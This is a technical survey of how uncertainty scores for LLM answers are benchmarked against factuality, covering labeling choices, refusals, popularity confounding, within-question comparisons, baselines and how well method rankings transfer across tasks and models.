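The same reversal happens with real models. In tests by Agnimo and colleagues, Llama 2 13B had a higher average supported share than Llama 2 7B (0.42 against 0.37) but a lower average F1 (0.31 against 0.38). The 7B model made about 35 claims per answer and the 13B model about 19.

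Their AUROC results count any answer with an F1 below 0.5 as an error. Because of the quota, this includes an answer with ten claims, all of them supported, which has an F1 of 0.48. An answer with 19 claims, the median for Llama 2 13B, passes only if at least 68% of them are supported, while one with 39 claims, the median for Mistral 7B, needs only 46%. A method that detects false claims perfectly would therefore still get a mediocre AUROC if many of the answers were short and accurate.

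F1 also doesn't measure whether an answer covers the important facts, since any 32 correct claims meet the quota. The share of claims that are supported is the more natural label for testing whether disagreement between sampled answers reveals false statements, because answers can agree with one another and all leave out the same facts. F1 suits users who consider a short answer a failure.

### Refusals

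Zhang and colleagues' penalized scores give each refusal a factuality of zero and an uncertainty of one, which can create a strong correlation by itself. The table shows the size of this effect for two uncertainty scores. On the prompts that GPT-4 answers, one score is uncorrelated with factuality, and the other has a Pearson coefficient of −0.60, like LUQ's for GPT-4. Both calculations use GPT-4's average factuality (0.81) and uncertainty (0.21) on those prompts, with an assumed standard deviation of 0.15 for each.

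| Share of refusals | Useless score | Score with −0.60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| 1% | −0.22 | −0.69 |
| 5% | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| 13.4% (GPT-4's rate) | −0.79 | −0.92 |

At GPT-4's refusal rate, the useless score would count as "strong", and the gap between the two scores would shrink from 0.60 to 0.13. Zhang and colleagues' main correlations do not include the penalty, but new coefficients computed from the penalized scores are likely to be inflated.

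Leaving out refusals also creates a problem, because the remaining prompts can differ from model to model. In their short-answer test, Agnimo and colleagues excluded 233 of 2,000 answers by Llama 2 7B but only 45 by Mistral 7B, mostly because the model had declined to answer. In another of their tests, the questions are about things that don't exist, so a refusal is the correct response. A refusal can therefore be scored as completely wrong, scored as completely right, or excluded. The clearest solution is to compute the coefficient for answered prompts only and report the refusal rate beside it.

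### When one model does several jobs

Bouchard and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to split answers into claims, merge the claims for the graph methods, write the questions for the question-based methods, and grade the claims. It was also one of the five models they tested.

As with LUQ-Atomic, using the same splitter for the score and the label can favor claim-based methods. Suppose a biography states five facts, of which four are true, and the other sampled answers support exactly those four. With one claim per fact, the label and the confidence score are both 0.80. If the splitter turns the false fact into three nested claims, both fall to 0.57. A method that compares whole answers doesn't use the list of claims, so its score stays the same while the label falls. The claim-based method would seem to predict factuality better, but only because its score and the label depend on the same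 split. Using different models to split the answers for the score and the label would reduce this advantage.

Using Gemini to grade its own answers carries a different risk. If Gemini has learned a false story about someone, its sampled answers will agree on the story, and it may be more likely to accept the story when grading. The Wikipedia article given to the grader should limit this. The results don't clearly favor Gemini. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest coefficient for closeness centrality on biographies, at 0.74 compared with 0.57 to 0.71 for the other models, but on science and geography the best AUROC for its individual claims is 0.67, below GPT-4o's 0.70.

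Model judges are still the best available choice for most benchmarks. They agree with people more often than word-overlap metrics do and are less sensitive to length, and a prompted judge needs no cut-off. Santilli and colleagues recommend them for these reasons but advise checking them against human labels on each new task.

Ielanskyi and colleagues' experiments support that advice. They had judges assess text written to satisfy given constraints, which a program can check exactly. A valid text may look nothing like the reference, and only the largest judges with a specially adapted prompt produced a ranking of uncertainty methods that correlated with the ranking from the program's checks.

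Swapping the judge is an easier check. Agnimo and colleagues graded their answers with Llama 3.1 70B and then again with a Qwen model. On long answers, the second judge was more lenient but ranked the answers in much the same order, so the comparison of uncertainty methods hardly changed. This suggests that the comparison doesn't depend much on how strict the judge is. But swapping judges does little to test the effect of gaps in Wikipedia, because those would affect any judge that relied on the same passages.

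## What else could produce the correlation, and which baselines reveal it?

Even if every label were right, a correlation benchmark would mostly compare easy subjects with hard ones. FactScore-Bio covers people at every level of fame, and models usually write more accurate biographies of the famous ones. A score that measured only fame would therefore correlate with factuality, even though it couldn't distinguish accurate biographies from inaccurate ones when the subjects were equally famous.

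LUQ scores vary with fame. Zhang and colleagues averaged factuality and uncertainty within each of the dataset's five frequency categories, which run from "very rare" to "very frequent" and reflect Wikipedia page views and co-occurrence counts in training text. Factuality rose and uncertainty fell as frequency increased, though GPT-4's averages stayed fairly level, possibly because it refused many of the prompts about obscure people. These averages don't show how well LUQ ranks people within a category. If the five categories were equally large, about four in five pairs of people would come from different categories, so the correlation would depend mainly on those pairs.

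### A correlation that disappears within groups

Here are eight invented biographies, four of famous people and four of obscure ones.

| Person | Fame | Uncertainty | Factuality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Famous | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | Famous | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | Famous | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | Famous | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 5 | Obscure | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 6 | Obscure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | Obscure | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 8 | Obscure | 0.7 | 0.5 |

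Over all eight people, the Pearson and Spearman coefficients are both −0.80. Both are zero among the famous people alone and among the obscure people alone. The score correctly orders all 16 pairs that contain one famous and one obscure person, but does no better than chance on pairs from the same group. A variable that is 1 for famous people and 0 for obscure ones has a coefficient of 0.89 with factuality, so it predicts factuality better than the uncertainty score.

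For any grouping of the prompts, the Pearson coefficient splits into two parts:

$$r = \eta_u\,\eta_f\, r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-\eta_u^2)(1-\eta_f^2)}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

Here $\eta_u^2$ and $\eta_f^2$ are the shares of the variance in uncertainty and factuality that lie between groups. $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation of the group averages, and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation after subtracting each group's average from its members' values. In the example, both shares are 0.8, $r_{\text{between}}$ is −1 and $r_{\text{within}}$ is 0, so the overall correlation is −0.80.

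Real scores probably fall somewhere in the middle. If differences between popularity groups accounted for half the variance in both uncertainty and factuality, and the group averages had a perfect negative correlation, a coefficient of −0.75 over all prompts would mean −0.50 within groups.

### Pooling models and topics

A benchmark that pools several models into one correlation has the same problem, because more accurate models may also give more consistent answers. Calculated from the averages that Zhang and colleagues report for their six models, the correlation between average LUQ score and average factuality is −0.97. A single coefficient over all the biographies would therefore partly reflect which model wrote each one. Their results aren't affected, because they computed a separate coefficient for each model.

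*Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) discusses a machine translation competition in which automatic quality measures correlated with human ratings at up to 0.9 across a large group of systems. Among only the four best systems, some of the correlations were negative. Four systems are too few for a reliable coefficient, but the high figure clearly depended on including bad systems that any reasonable measure could identify.

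Pooling topics can also hide a relationship. Suppose an uncertainty score has a correlation of −0.60 with factuality within every topic, but the model's answers vary most on the topics it knows best. If half the variance in the score and half the variance in factuality lie between topics, and the topic averages have a perfect positive correlation, the overall correlation is +0.20. Open prompts could cause this, since a model can give many different correct facts about a well-documented mountain. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) lists vague prompts, ambiguity and random sampling as sources of variation that are hard to separate from missing knowledge.

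Bouchard and colleagues' science and geography set also pools four categories, and separate coefficients for each would help explain why many methods did poorly there. The mix of questions within a subject can also matter. *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers* (2025) found that entropy predicted errors much better on questions that required little or no reasoning, and that the proportion of such questions was the key factor behind differences between subject areas.

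### Difficulty among correctly answered problems

Fame is only one reason a prompt is easy or hard. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (November 2026) measured difficulty more directly, as the share of other language models that got a problem wrong. They used eight reference models and 500 problems from each of two mathematics collections. When they tested a model's scores, they left that model out of the difficulty calculation so that its own mistakes couldn't create a correlation.

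Semantic entropy, computed from seven sampled answers, had an average Spearman correlation with difficulty of about 0.51 on both collections. The average was still 0.44 (0.40 on one collection and 0.48 on the other) among problems that the model under test had answered correctly, but only 0.14 among those it had answered incorrectly.

Bao and colleagues conclude that entropy contains information about a problem's difficulty beyond what it predicts about the model's correctness. This holds when correctness is judged from a single answer, but a model can get a problem right by luck. A problem it solves 60% of the time may be grouped as correct with one it always solves, even though sampled answers to the first will vary more. Separating difficulty from the model's reliability would require holding constant the share of correct answers over many attempts.

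Solution length did better than semantic entropy on the correctly answered problems, with an average correlation of 0.54. The comparison is rough because the length results cover eight models per collection and the entropy results cover only four. Still, semantic entropy required seven answers beyond the one needed to count tokens.

It isn't clear that difficulty should count as a confounder. In the Messi and John Smith example, obscurity flattens the model's probabilities, which causes both the disagreement and the errors. A score that tracks fame for this reason is working as intended. But a correlation across prompts can't distinguish it from a score based on the name alone, and if the name is enough to predict factuality, there is no need to generate ten extra biographies.

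### How far popularity alone goes

Few studies have tested popularity alone as a predictor of factuality in long answers. The most relevant is Gottesman and Geva's *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (2024). They trained a simple classifier to predict a biography's FActScore from the model's internal state as it read the person's name, before it wrote anything. As a baseline, they used the number of views of the person's Wikipedia page.

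For Vicuna-13B, raw page views had a Pearson correlation of only 0.37 with factuality, and the paper's main text describes popularity as a poor predictor. But according to a footnote, taking the logarithm of the views and applying thresholds raised the correlation to 0.65, almost the same as the classifier's 0.66. A few celebrities get vastly more page views than everyone else, and the logarithm reduces the influence of these outliers.

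In tests by Zhang and colleagues, LUQ's coefficient was −0.72 for the larger Vicuna-33B. A page-view count may therefore do nearly as well as comparing several sampled biographies. The evidence is weak, because the two studies used different models and the popularity test covered only about 100 people, which gives an interval of 0.52 to 0.75. According to the footnote, Vicuna-13B was also the exception, as the classifier had a clearer lead over popularity for the other models.

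Popularity may also be a worse predictor for newer models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted 600 subjects into three popularity groups by the number of statements about them in the database Wikidata. From the least to the most popular group, the share of the model's claims that were correct rose from 0.37 to 0.48 for DeepSeek V3.2, fell from 0.69 to 0.62 for GPT-5.4, and changed little for Llama 4 Scout. GPT-5.4 covered more of the known facts about popular subjects, so it may have been more selective in what it claimed about obscure ones. For a model like this, popularity couldn't produce the usual correlation between uncertainty and factuality.

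A comparison should also report how it measures popularity. *KGHaluBench* (2026) combines page views, links from other entries, neighbors in a knowledge graph and the length of the Wikipedia page. Page length is risky when the labels come from the same page, because it also affects the labels.

### Partial correlation and stratification

Partial correlation estimates how closely two quantities are related once a third is held constant. With $u$ for uncertainty, $f$ for factuality and $p$ for popularity, it is

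$$r_{uf \cdot p} = \frac{r_{uf} - r_{up}\, r_{fp}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{up}^2)(1 - r_{fp}^2)}}$$

In the eight-person example, the correlations are −0.80 between uncertainty and factuality, −0.89 between uncertainty and fame, and 0.89 between factuality and fame. The numerator of the partial correlation is zero, so the uncertainty score adds no information about factuality once fame is known.

The formula also limits how much of the correlation popularity can explain. Since $r_{up}$ can't go below −1, the numerator can reach zero only if popularity correlates with factuality at least as strongly as the score does. If LUQ's correlation of −0.72 with factuality and popularity's correlation of 0.65 applied to the same model, popularity as measured couldn't explain all of LUQ's correlation. The partial correlation would be −0.66 if LUQ's correlation with popularity were −0.4, and −0.44 if it were −0.8.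 Zhang and colleagues' scores and a list of page views would be enough to calculate the actual value.

Partial correlation removes only part of the confounding when popularity is measured poorly. In the eight-person example, if page views correlated at only 0.8 with true fame and the errors were random, the partial correlation would be −0.59 instead of zero, and the useless score would look valuable. The formula also assumes straight-line relationships. Using ranks relaxes this assumption, so that the relationships only have to keep rising or keep falling.

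The popularity of the answer, not just of the question, could also produce the correlation. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured confidence as the answer's average token probability and computed its partial Spearman correlation with the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the answer, controlling for the popularity of each. The correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.60 for films and from 0.36 to 0.61 for songs, but was close to zero for most models on basketball.

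Much of this relationship remained when the answers were wrong. For Llama-3-8B on songs, the partial correlation was 0.46 among wrong answers and 0.16 among right ones. So a familiar but false pairing can get high confidence, and controlling only for the fame of the person in the prompt wouldn't reveal this.

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, varied popularity experimentally instead of adjusting for it. They kept multiple-choice questions and their correct answers fixed and changed how well known the wrong options were. Across 22 models, as the chosen option went from little known to famous, accuracy fell from 0.45 to 0.03 while confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59. The design exaggerates the drop in accuracy because several versions of the test made every wrong option more popular than the right one, but confidence still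 did not fall with accuracy.

Stratification is simpler than partial correlation. It divides the prompts into groups with similar popularity, computes the coefficient within each group and averages the results. It assumes nothing about the shape of the relationship between popularity and factuality, and the separate coefficients show whether a score works only for some groups, such as obscure people. Small groups make these coefficients imprecise. With 500 prompts in five equal groups, a coefficient of −0.50 in one group has a confidence interval of −0.63 to −0.34. Restriction of range also weakens the coefficients. Wider groups reduce both problems but leave differences in popularity within each group.

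Both techniques can remove too much. If obscurity causes errors by making the model uncertain, holding obscurity constant also removes differences in uncertainty that the score measured correctly. The adjusted coefficient measures how much the score helps predict factuality beyond popularity, and a benchmark should report it alongside the ordinary coefficient.

### Several answers to one prompt

Comparing answers to the same prompt holds everything about the subject constant, including unmeasured causes of difficulty. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) pairs a right and a wrong answer to the same question and counts how often the right answer has the higher confidence score, where guessing would give 50%.

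*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the usual AUROC, computed over all answers, can differ from the AUROC within each question. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. Nine answers to the first question are right, and all ten have a confidence of 1. Only one answer to the second is right, and all ten have a confidence of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all 20 answers but 0.5 within each question, because right and wrong answers to the same question have the same confidence.

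They then tested four measures based on token probabilities, using five models and three sets of mathematics and science questions. For every model and measure, confidence separated easy questions from hard ones better than it separated right from wrong answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, the within-question results were close to chance. The comparison somewhat favors separating easy from hard questions, because that test averages confidence over several answers to each question, and the average is less noisy than the confidence of a single answer.

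For long answers, this test works only with confidence scores, such as the value $C(y_i)$ that LUQ computes for each answer.

Translation researchers have long used both kinds of comparison. *Ties Matter* (2023) contrasts a single correlation over all translations with an average of correlations computed separately for each source sentence. A 2024 competition included "sentinel" measures, which lacked essential information, to check which calculations are fair. One of them received only the source sentence, not the translation, so it should have ranked near the bottom. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), it ranks 25th under three ways of measuring agreement with human ratings but 13th under a fourth. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) notes that such sentinels exposed possible unfairness in correlations over pooled translations. A measure can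 do well there just by predicting which sentences are hard to translate.

Applying this to biographies would be more expensive, because every sampled answer needs a label. Grading ten biographies for each of 500 people with BAFE would cost about $350 instead of $35. Answers to one prompt probably also differ less in factuality than answers about different people, so labeling errors would affect the results more. If all the samples repeat one false story, the prompt contributes almost nothing to the test. A score that fails this test may still help someone who only needs to decide which people's biographies to check first.

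### Baselines for a new method

A baseline is a simple alternative that a new method should beat under the same conditions. Each baseline in the table tests a different explanation for a high correlation.

| Baseline | What it uses | What a clear win over it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer length | Number of tokens or claims in the graded answer | The score reflects more than length |
| Popularity | Logarithm of page views | The score reflects more than fame |
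| Question-only predictor | The prompt, plus labels for some training prompts | The score reflects more than the topic or type of question |
| Word overlap | ROUGE-L between sampled answers | Comparing meanings helps |
| BERTScore or embedding similarity | Whole sampled answers | Splitting answers or running an NLI model is worthwhile |
| Stated confidence | One extra request asking the model how sure it is | Sampling is worth its cost |
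| Token probability, where available | The probabilities for one answer | Disagreement adds something to the model's own probabilities |

Some of these baselines are already common. Agnimo and colleagues include the number of generated tokens to check whether other scores add any information beyond length. BERTScore and embeddings have done well enough on biographies that every evaluation of a new method should include one of them as a baseline.

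Question-only predictors are much rarer. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, built one from a 22.7-million-parameter sentence encoder, which turns a question into a vector. They trained a classifier to predict from the vector whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. The encoder is too small to store many of the answers, and it received no information from Llama, yet the classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six question sets.

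A predictor that sees only the question can learn that a model is good at science and bad at history, or that a question with two possible answers is easier than an open one. On the ParaRel questions, its AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58 when the test questions came from different subject areas than the training questions. The AUROC of a classifier that used Llama's internal states fell from 0.89 to 0.70, so its lead over the question-only predictor grew from 0.06 to 0.13.

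One of the six sets required long answers, and on that set the question-only predictor scored 0.69, while a score based on the probability of the answer's first token was no better than chance. Seo and colleagues didn't test methods that compare sampled answers, and Gottesman and Geva compared popularity with classifiers that used internal states. No one seems to have directly compared either baseline with LUQ or a similar black-box method on biographies yet.

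The closest test of black-box scores comes from a different task, deciding when a model should look up documents before answering. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (Marina, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) compared uncertainty scores, including the eigenvalue sum, with features from outside the model, such as page views, word frequency and question type, for making this decision with Llama 3.1 8B. On each of six sets of 500 questions, the best outside feature came within 1.4 percentage points of the best uncertainty score in final accuracy.

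Marina and colleagues take this as evidence that outside information can replace uncertainty scores. But on five of the six sets, looking up documents for every question also came within 1.6 points of using the best uncertainty score to decide when to look them up. Better decisions could add little on those sets, so the test couldn't separate good predictors from bad ones. On the remaining set, TriviaQA, the five most useful features in a combined predictor were all uncertainty scores.

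### Equal samples and equal tuning

A comparison with baselines is fair only if every method gets the same resources. All methods that use sampled answers should use the same samples, drawn at the same temperature, and predict the same labels. Otherwise a method with five samples could beat a baseline with one just because it has more samples. Question-based methods request many additional short answers, so their results should also appear next to those of a simpler method that uses the same number of tokens to generate extra biographies.

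Tuning can also produce an advantage. If 13 versions of a method are equally good and their measured coefficients differ only by independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best will look about 0.03 better than the average. Researchers should choose the embedding model, the kernel time or the eigenvalue cutoff on separate prompts, and give the baselines the same number of tuning attempts.

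A question-only predictor learns from factuality labels, which LUQ doesn't use, so comparing the two directly favors the predictor. A fairer test is to train one predictor on the question and its popularity, and another on those plus the uncertainty score, then use both to predict factuality for new prompts. A paired bootstrap on the difference in their performance would show whether the sampled answers added anything beyond the question and its popularity.

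## Do the rankings carry over to other models, tasks and kinds of error?

Most of the comparisons so far use biographies. Two studies from 2026 tested large numbers of uncertainty methods on other tasks, such as summarizing documents and answering short factual questions. Both report AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones rather than correlations, and neither found a method that performed best in every setting.

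### Forty-six methods on four tasks

Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 methods, both black-box and white-box, on answers by Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, three open-weight models from 2023. Each of the four tasks has its own definition of an error:

- **RAGTruth** asks the model to summarize a text, answer a question about a passage or put structured data into words. An answer is wrong if human annotators found anything in it that the supplied material contradicts or doesn't support.
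- **PreciseWikiQA** asks short questions based on Wikipedia pages, which the model can't consult.
- **LongWiki** asks for long answers on Wikipedia topics. An answer is wrong if its F1 score, which rewards both accuracy and the number of supported claims, is below 0.5.
- **NonExistentRefusal** asks about things that don't exist. An answer is wrong if the model accepts the false premise.

The study used these three models because RAGTruth's annotations cover only a fixed set of answers by six models, and these were the small ones with open weights. They are weak by current standards. On PreciseWikiQA, between 86% and 93% of the answers the study evaluated were wrong.

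The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models. The first row is a baseline that only counts the tokens in the answer, and the last two methods need token probabilities. "Entailment" and "contradiction" indicate which NLI probability the score uses to measure similarity.

| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer length | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
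| LUQ | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Degree score, entailment | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Degree score, contradiction | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Eccentricity, entailment | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Eccentricity, contradiction | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Eigenvalue sum, contradiction | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Number of semantic sets | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
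| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

Kernel entropy follows the same pattern. Its AUROCs for Mistral and Llama 2 7B were 0.80 and 0.70 on PreciseWikiQA, 0.58 for both on LongWiki, 0.50 for both on NonExistentRefusal, and 0.29 and 0.47 on RAGTruth.

The black-box scores are useful for short answers and somewhat useful for long ones. On the other two tasks, most are no better than chance or correlate with factuality in the wrong direction.

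### Long answers

On LongWiki, the best black-box scores slightly outperformed every method that uses token probabilities, the best of which reached 0.62. Answer length had an AUROC of 0.49, which is about chance, so it can't explain the black-box scores' success.

The best choice of similarity changed between short and long answers. For the degree score, entailment did better on PreciseWikiQA (0.75 against 0.69) and contradiction did better on LongWiki (0.65 against 0.57). This is likely because accurate long answers can contain different facts without contradicting each other, as with Bouchard and colleagues' science prompts.

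An AUROC of 0.65 is still low compared with the 0.73 to 0.91 that LUQ's Spearman coefficients on biographies imply for GPT-4 and Gemini. The LongWiki label may explain part of the gap, since it counts some short, accurate answers as errors. AlignScore, which checks whether one text supports another, reached only 0.67 on the same answers even when given the Wikipedia page for comparison.

The method called LUQ in this study also differs from the original. According to the formula Agnimo and colleagues give for their software, it applies the two-way ratio to pairs of whole answers without splitting them into sentences. This makes it closely related to the degree score, and the two have the same AUROC on LongWiki when the degree score uses contradiction. The result therefore doesn't show how well sentence-by-sentence checking works outside biographies.

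### When agreement goes with errors

For Mistral's answers on RAGTruth, LUQ had an AUROC of 0.31, which means that 69% of the time, an answer with an unsupported statement had a *lower* uncertainty score than an answer without one.

The definition of an error is one possible explanation. If a model adds a true fact from memory to every summary of a document, all its samples agree, but the annotators count the fact as unsupported. Pooling three kinds of request could also reverse the relationship. Putting structured data into words, for example, might produce long, similar answers that often contain an unsupported detail, while answers to questions about a passage might be shorter and more varied. Longer answers did contain errors more often. For Llama 2 13B, the share of faulty answers rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of answers to 85% in the longest fifth.

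A reversed score is still informative because a user could flip its sign, but they would need labeled answers from the same task to know that it was reversed.

On NonExistentRefusal, answer length in tokens alone reached an AUROC of 0.87 for Llama 2 13B, presumably because a refusal is shorter than an invented description. Averaged over all four tasks, length did better than the best black-box method, eccentricity with contradiction, with an AUROC of about 0.62 compared with about 0.57.

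### How far the rankings agree

Agnimo and colleagues ranked the methods for each of the 12 combinations of task and model. They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of method pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. Without ties, the share in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$.

| What changes | Kendall's $\tau$ | Pairs in the same order |
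| --- | --- | --- |
| The task, with the same model | 0.09 to 0.13 | 55% to 57% |
| The model, on LongWiki | 0.71 | 86% |
| The model, on PreciseWikiQA | 0.66 | 83% |
| The model, on RAGTruth | 0.34 | 67% |
| The model, on NonExistentRefusal | 0.30 | 65% |

Knowing which of two methods did better on one task is therefore almost no help in predicting which will do better on another. Rankings carried over much better between models, at least for questions about Wikipedia topics, though all three models are small and of similar age.

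Chance accounts for some of the disagreement. Llama 2 7B correctly rejected only 72 of the 2,000 false premises, which makes its AUROCs on that task imprecise. But sampling error alone is unlikely to explain such low agreement between tasks, because the rankings on LongWiki and PreciseWikiQA were stable when only the model changed. The tasks differ in topic, answer length and labeling, so the study can't show which of these differences changes the rankings.

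It was easier to predict which methods would rank worst than which would rank best. Two white-box methods that measure how far an answer's internal representation is from those of training examples were among the bottom five in 10 of the 12 combinations. Within RAGTruth, the ranking was similar for statements that contradicted the source and statements that had no basis in it.

### Twenty-four black-box methods on newer models

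In June 2026, Wang and Zhang compared 24 black-box methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. Three of their datasets have open-ended questions: TriviaQA contains quiz questions, HotpotQA requires combining several facts, and CoQA consists of conversations about a passage. For the fourth, TruthfulQA, they used the multiple-choice version. They tested each method on 500 questions per dataset and usually sampled five answers per question for methods that needed repeated answers.

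Eleven of the methods compare sampled answers. The table shows results for eight of them over the 12 combinations of open dataset and model. The last column shows the number of combinations in which a method had the highest AUROC of the eleven.

| Method | Average AUROC | Lowest | Highest | Times first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | 0.783 | 0.722 | 0.844 | 3 |
| Degree score | 0.782 | 0.717 | 0.837 | 2 |
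| Kernel entropy | 0.781 | 0.714 | 0.837 | 0 |
| Eigenvalue sum | 0.776 | 0.696 | 0.827 | 0 |
| SPUQ (also rewords the question) | 0.776 | 0.705 | 0.845 | 3 |
| Eccentricity | 0.772 | 0.721 | 0.813 | 1 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.765 | 0.718 | 0.817 | 1 |
| Semantic entropy, discrete | 0.761 | 0.693 | 0.824 | 0 |

Seven of the eleven methods came first at least once. Kernel entropy never did, but its average is within 0.002 of the best. With 500 questions, a single AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02 at best. For GPT-5-mini on CoQA it is about 0.06, because the model got roughly 95% of the questions right, leaving only about 25 errors to detect. The paper gives no paired confidence intervals, and the order of the top few methods could easily be due to chance.

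The comparison between NLI models and embeddings is more informative, because the degree score and embedding similarity both average the similarity between pairs of answers and differ only in how they measure it. The degree score, which uses an NLI model, had the higher AUROC in 10 of 12 combinations. On biographies, where NLI models compare whole answers poorly, embedding similarity usually ranked higher. Wang and Zhang suggest that NLI models do better on short questions because two answers can have similar embeddings and still conflict on a name or date.

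The study also included four methods that use only the model's stated confidence. With a single request, their average AUROCs ranged from 0.698 to 0.771, below the best in the table. Combining stated confidence from repeated requests raised the averages to between 0.790 and 0.825, above every method in the table. One of the four, VPD, has the model list several possible answers with probabilities that add up to one. It averaged 0.825 with repeated requests and 0.771 with a single request, about the same as eccentricity with five samples. SteerConf, which prompts the model for an answer and a confidence while encouraging more or less caution, had the highest average, at 0.826. VPD was best on TriviaQA, SteerConf on HotpotQA, and DiNCo, which combines stated confidence with agreement between samples, on CoQA.

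These results provide little evidence about long answers. Wang and Zhang describe LUQ and the claim graph but didn't test either. The 46-method study did test LUQ, but in a version that compares whole answers. So neither broad study tested a black-box method that checks separate claims, the approach that did so well on biographies.

### Agreement without truth, and truth without agreement

A model may give the same wrong answer every time, or different answers that are all right, so disagreement does not always coincide with error. The table includes the earlier question about Zeus and one from the Goloburda dataset (described below), "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."

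| Sampled answers | Discrete semantic entropy | Share of answers that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All "Olympia" (right) | 0 | 0% |
| All "Corinth" (wrong) | 0 | 100% |
| Half "Olympia", half "Corinth" | 0.69 | 50% |
| Half Royalists, half Parliamentarians (both right) | 0.69 | 0% |

Semantic entropy can't separate the first two rows or the last two, and more samples wouldn't help. The same is true of any score that depends only on how much the answers disagree.

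### Repeated errors

TruthfulQA contains questions that many people get wrong because of a misconception. A model that learned the misconception from its training text may repeat it in every sample.

In the multiple-choice test by Wang and Zhang, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of only 0.69, and 0.66 for GPT-5-mini. If every right answer were unanimous, and a share $s$ of the wrong answers were unanimous too, semantic entropy would give all of these a score of zero. Counting ties as half, its AUROC would be

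$$A = 1 - \frac{s}{2}$$

An AUROC of 0.69 would then mean that 62% of the errors were unanimous. The real share is probably different, because models also vary their answers to questions they get right, but the example shows how quickly repeated errors lower the AUROC.

Methods that made the model consider the other options did much better. T3, which has the model justify every option before giving its confidence in each, reached 0.86. VPD over repeated requests reached 0.84, 0.15 ahead of semantic entropy, compared with a lead of 0.06 on the open questions. Repeated errors could explain the wider lead, because a model that never chooses the right option may still give it some credit when asked about it directly. The fixed list of options could also explain part of the difference, because it tells these methods which alternatives to consider.

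In long answers, repeated errors affect only some of the claims. Let $v$ be the share of an answer's claims that are inventions and vary between samples, and $c$ the share that are false but appear in every sample. Factuality is then $1 - v - c$. If $v$ and $c$ are unrelated, a score that measures $v$ perfectly has a Pearson correlation with factuality of

$$r = -\frac{\sigma_v}{\sqrt{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_c^2}}$$

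where $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_c$ are the standard deviations across prompts. With $\sigma_v = 0.20$ and $\sigma_c = 0.10$, the coefficient is −0.89. Suppose a newer model invents much less but keeps its learned mistakes, so that $\sigma_v$ falls to 0.05. The coefficient weakens to −0.45, although the score still measures the inventions perfectly. The fall would be smaller if both kinds of error were more common for the same obscure subjects.

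### Questions with several right answers

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested how much harmless disagreement affects uncertainty scores. They started with questions that have a list of right answers and had GPT-5 write three versions of each. One version has a single right answer. Another, like the question about the English Civil War, accepts any answer on the list. The third leaves out a detail the model needs, so the right response is to ask for clarification. After people checked the versions, 539 sets of three remained.

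The study covered 16 methods and five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1. It measured performance with the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 1 if discarding the most uncertain answers works as well as possible and 0 if it works no better than discarding answers at random. The table gives averages over the five models for some of the methods. Semantic density and the version of semantic entropy used here need token probabilities.

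| Method | One right answer | Several right answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 |
| Eigenvalue sum | 0.580 | 0.420 |
| Degree score | 0.555 | 0.394 |
| Eccentricity | 0.553 | 0.415 |
| Number of semantic sets | 0.448 | 0.302 |

All 16 methods did worse on questions with several right answers than on questions with one, and their ranking changed. Eccentricity rose from 14th to 6th, while semantic density fell from 1st to 11th and stated confidence from 2nd to last. These last two methods lost the most, but they would have ranked highest on a benchmark that contained only questions with one right answer.

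Harmless disagreement explains why methods based on sampled answers did worse, but it doesn't directly explain why stated confidence also did much worse, since that method doesn't compare samples. The versions may differ in other ways too. Accepting any answer on a list, for example, makes a question easier, so the remaining errors may be of a different kind.

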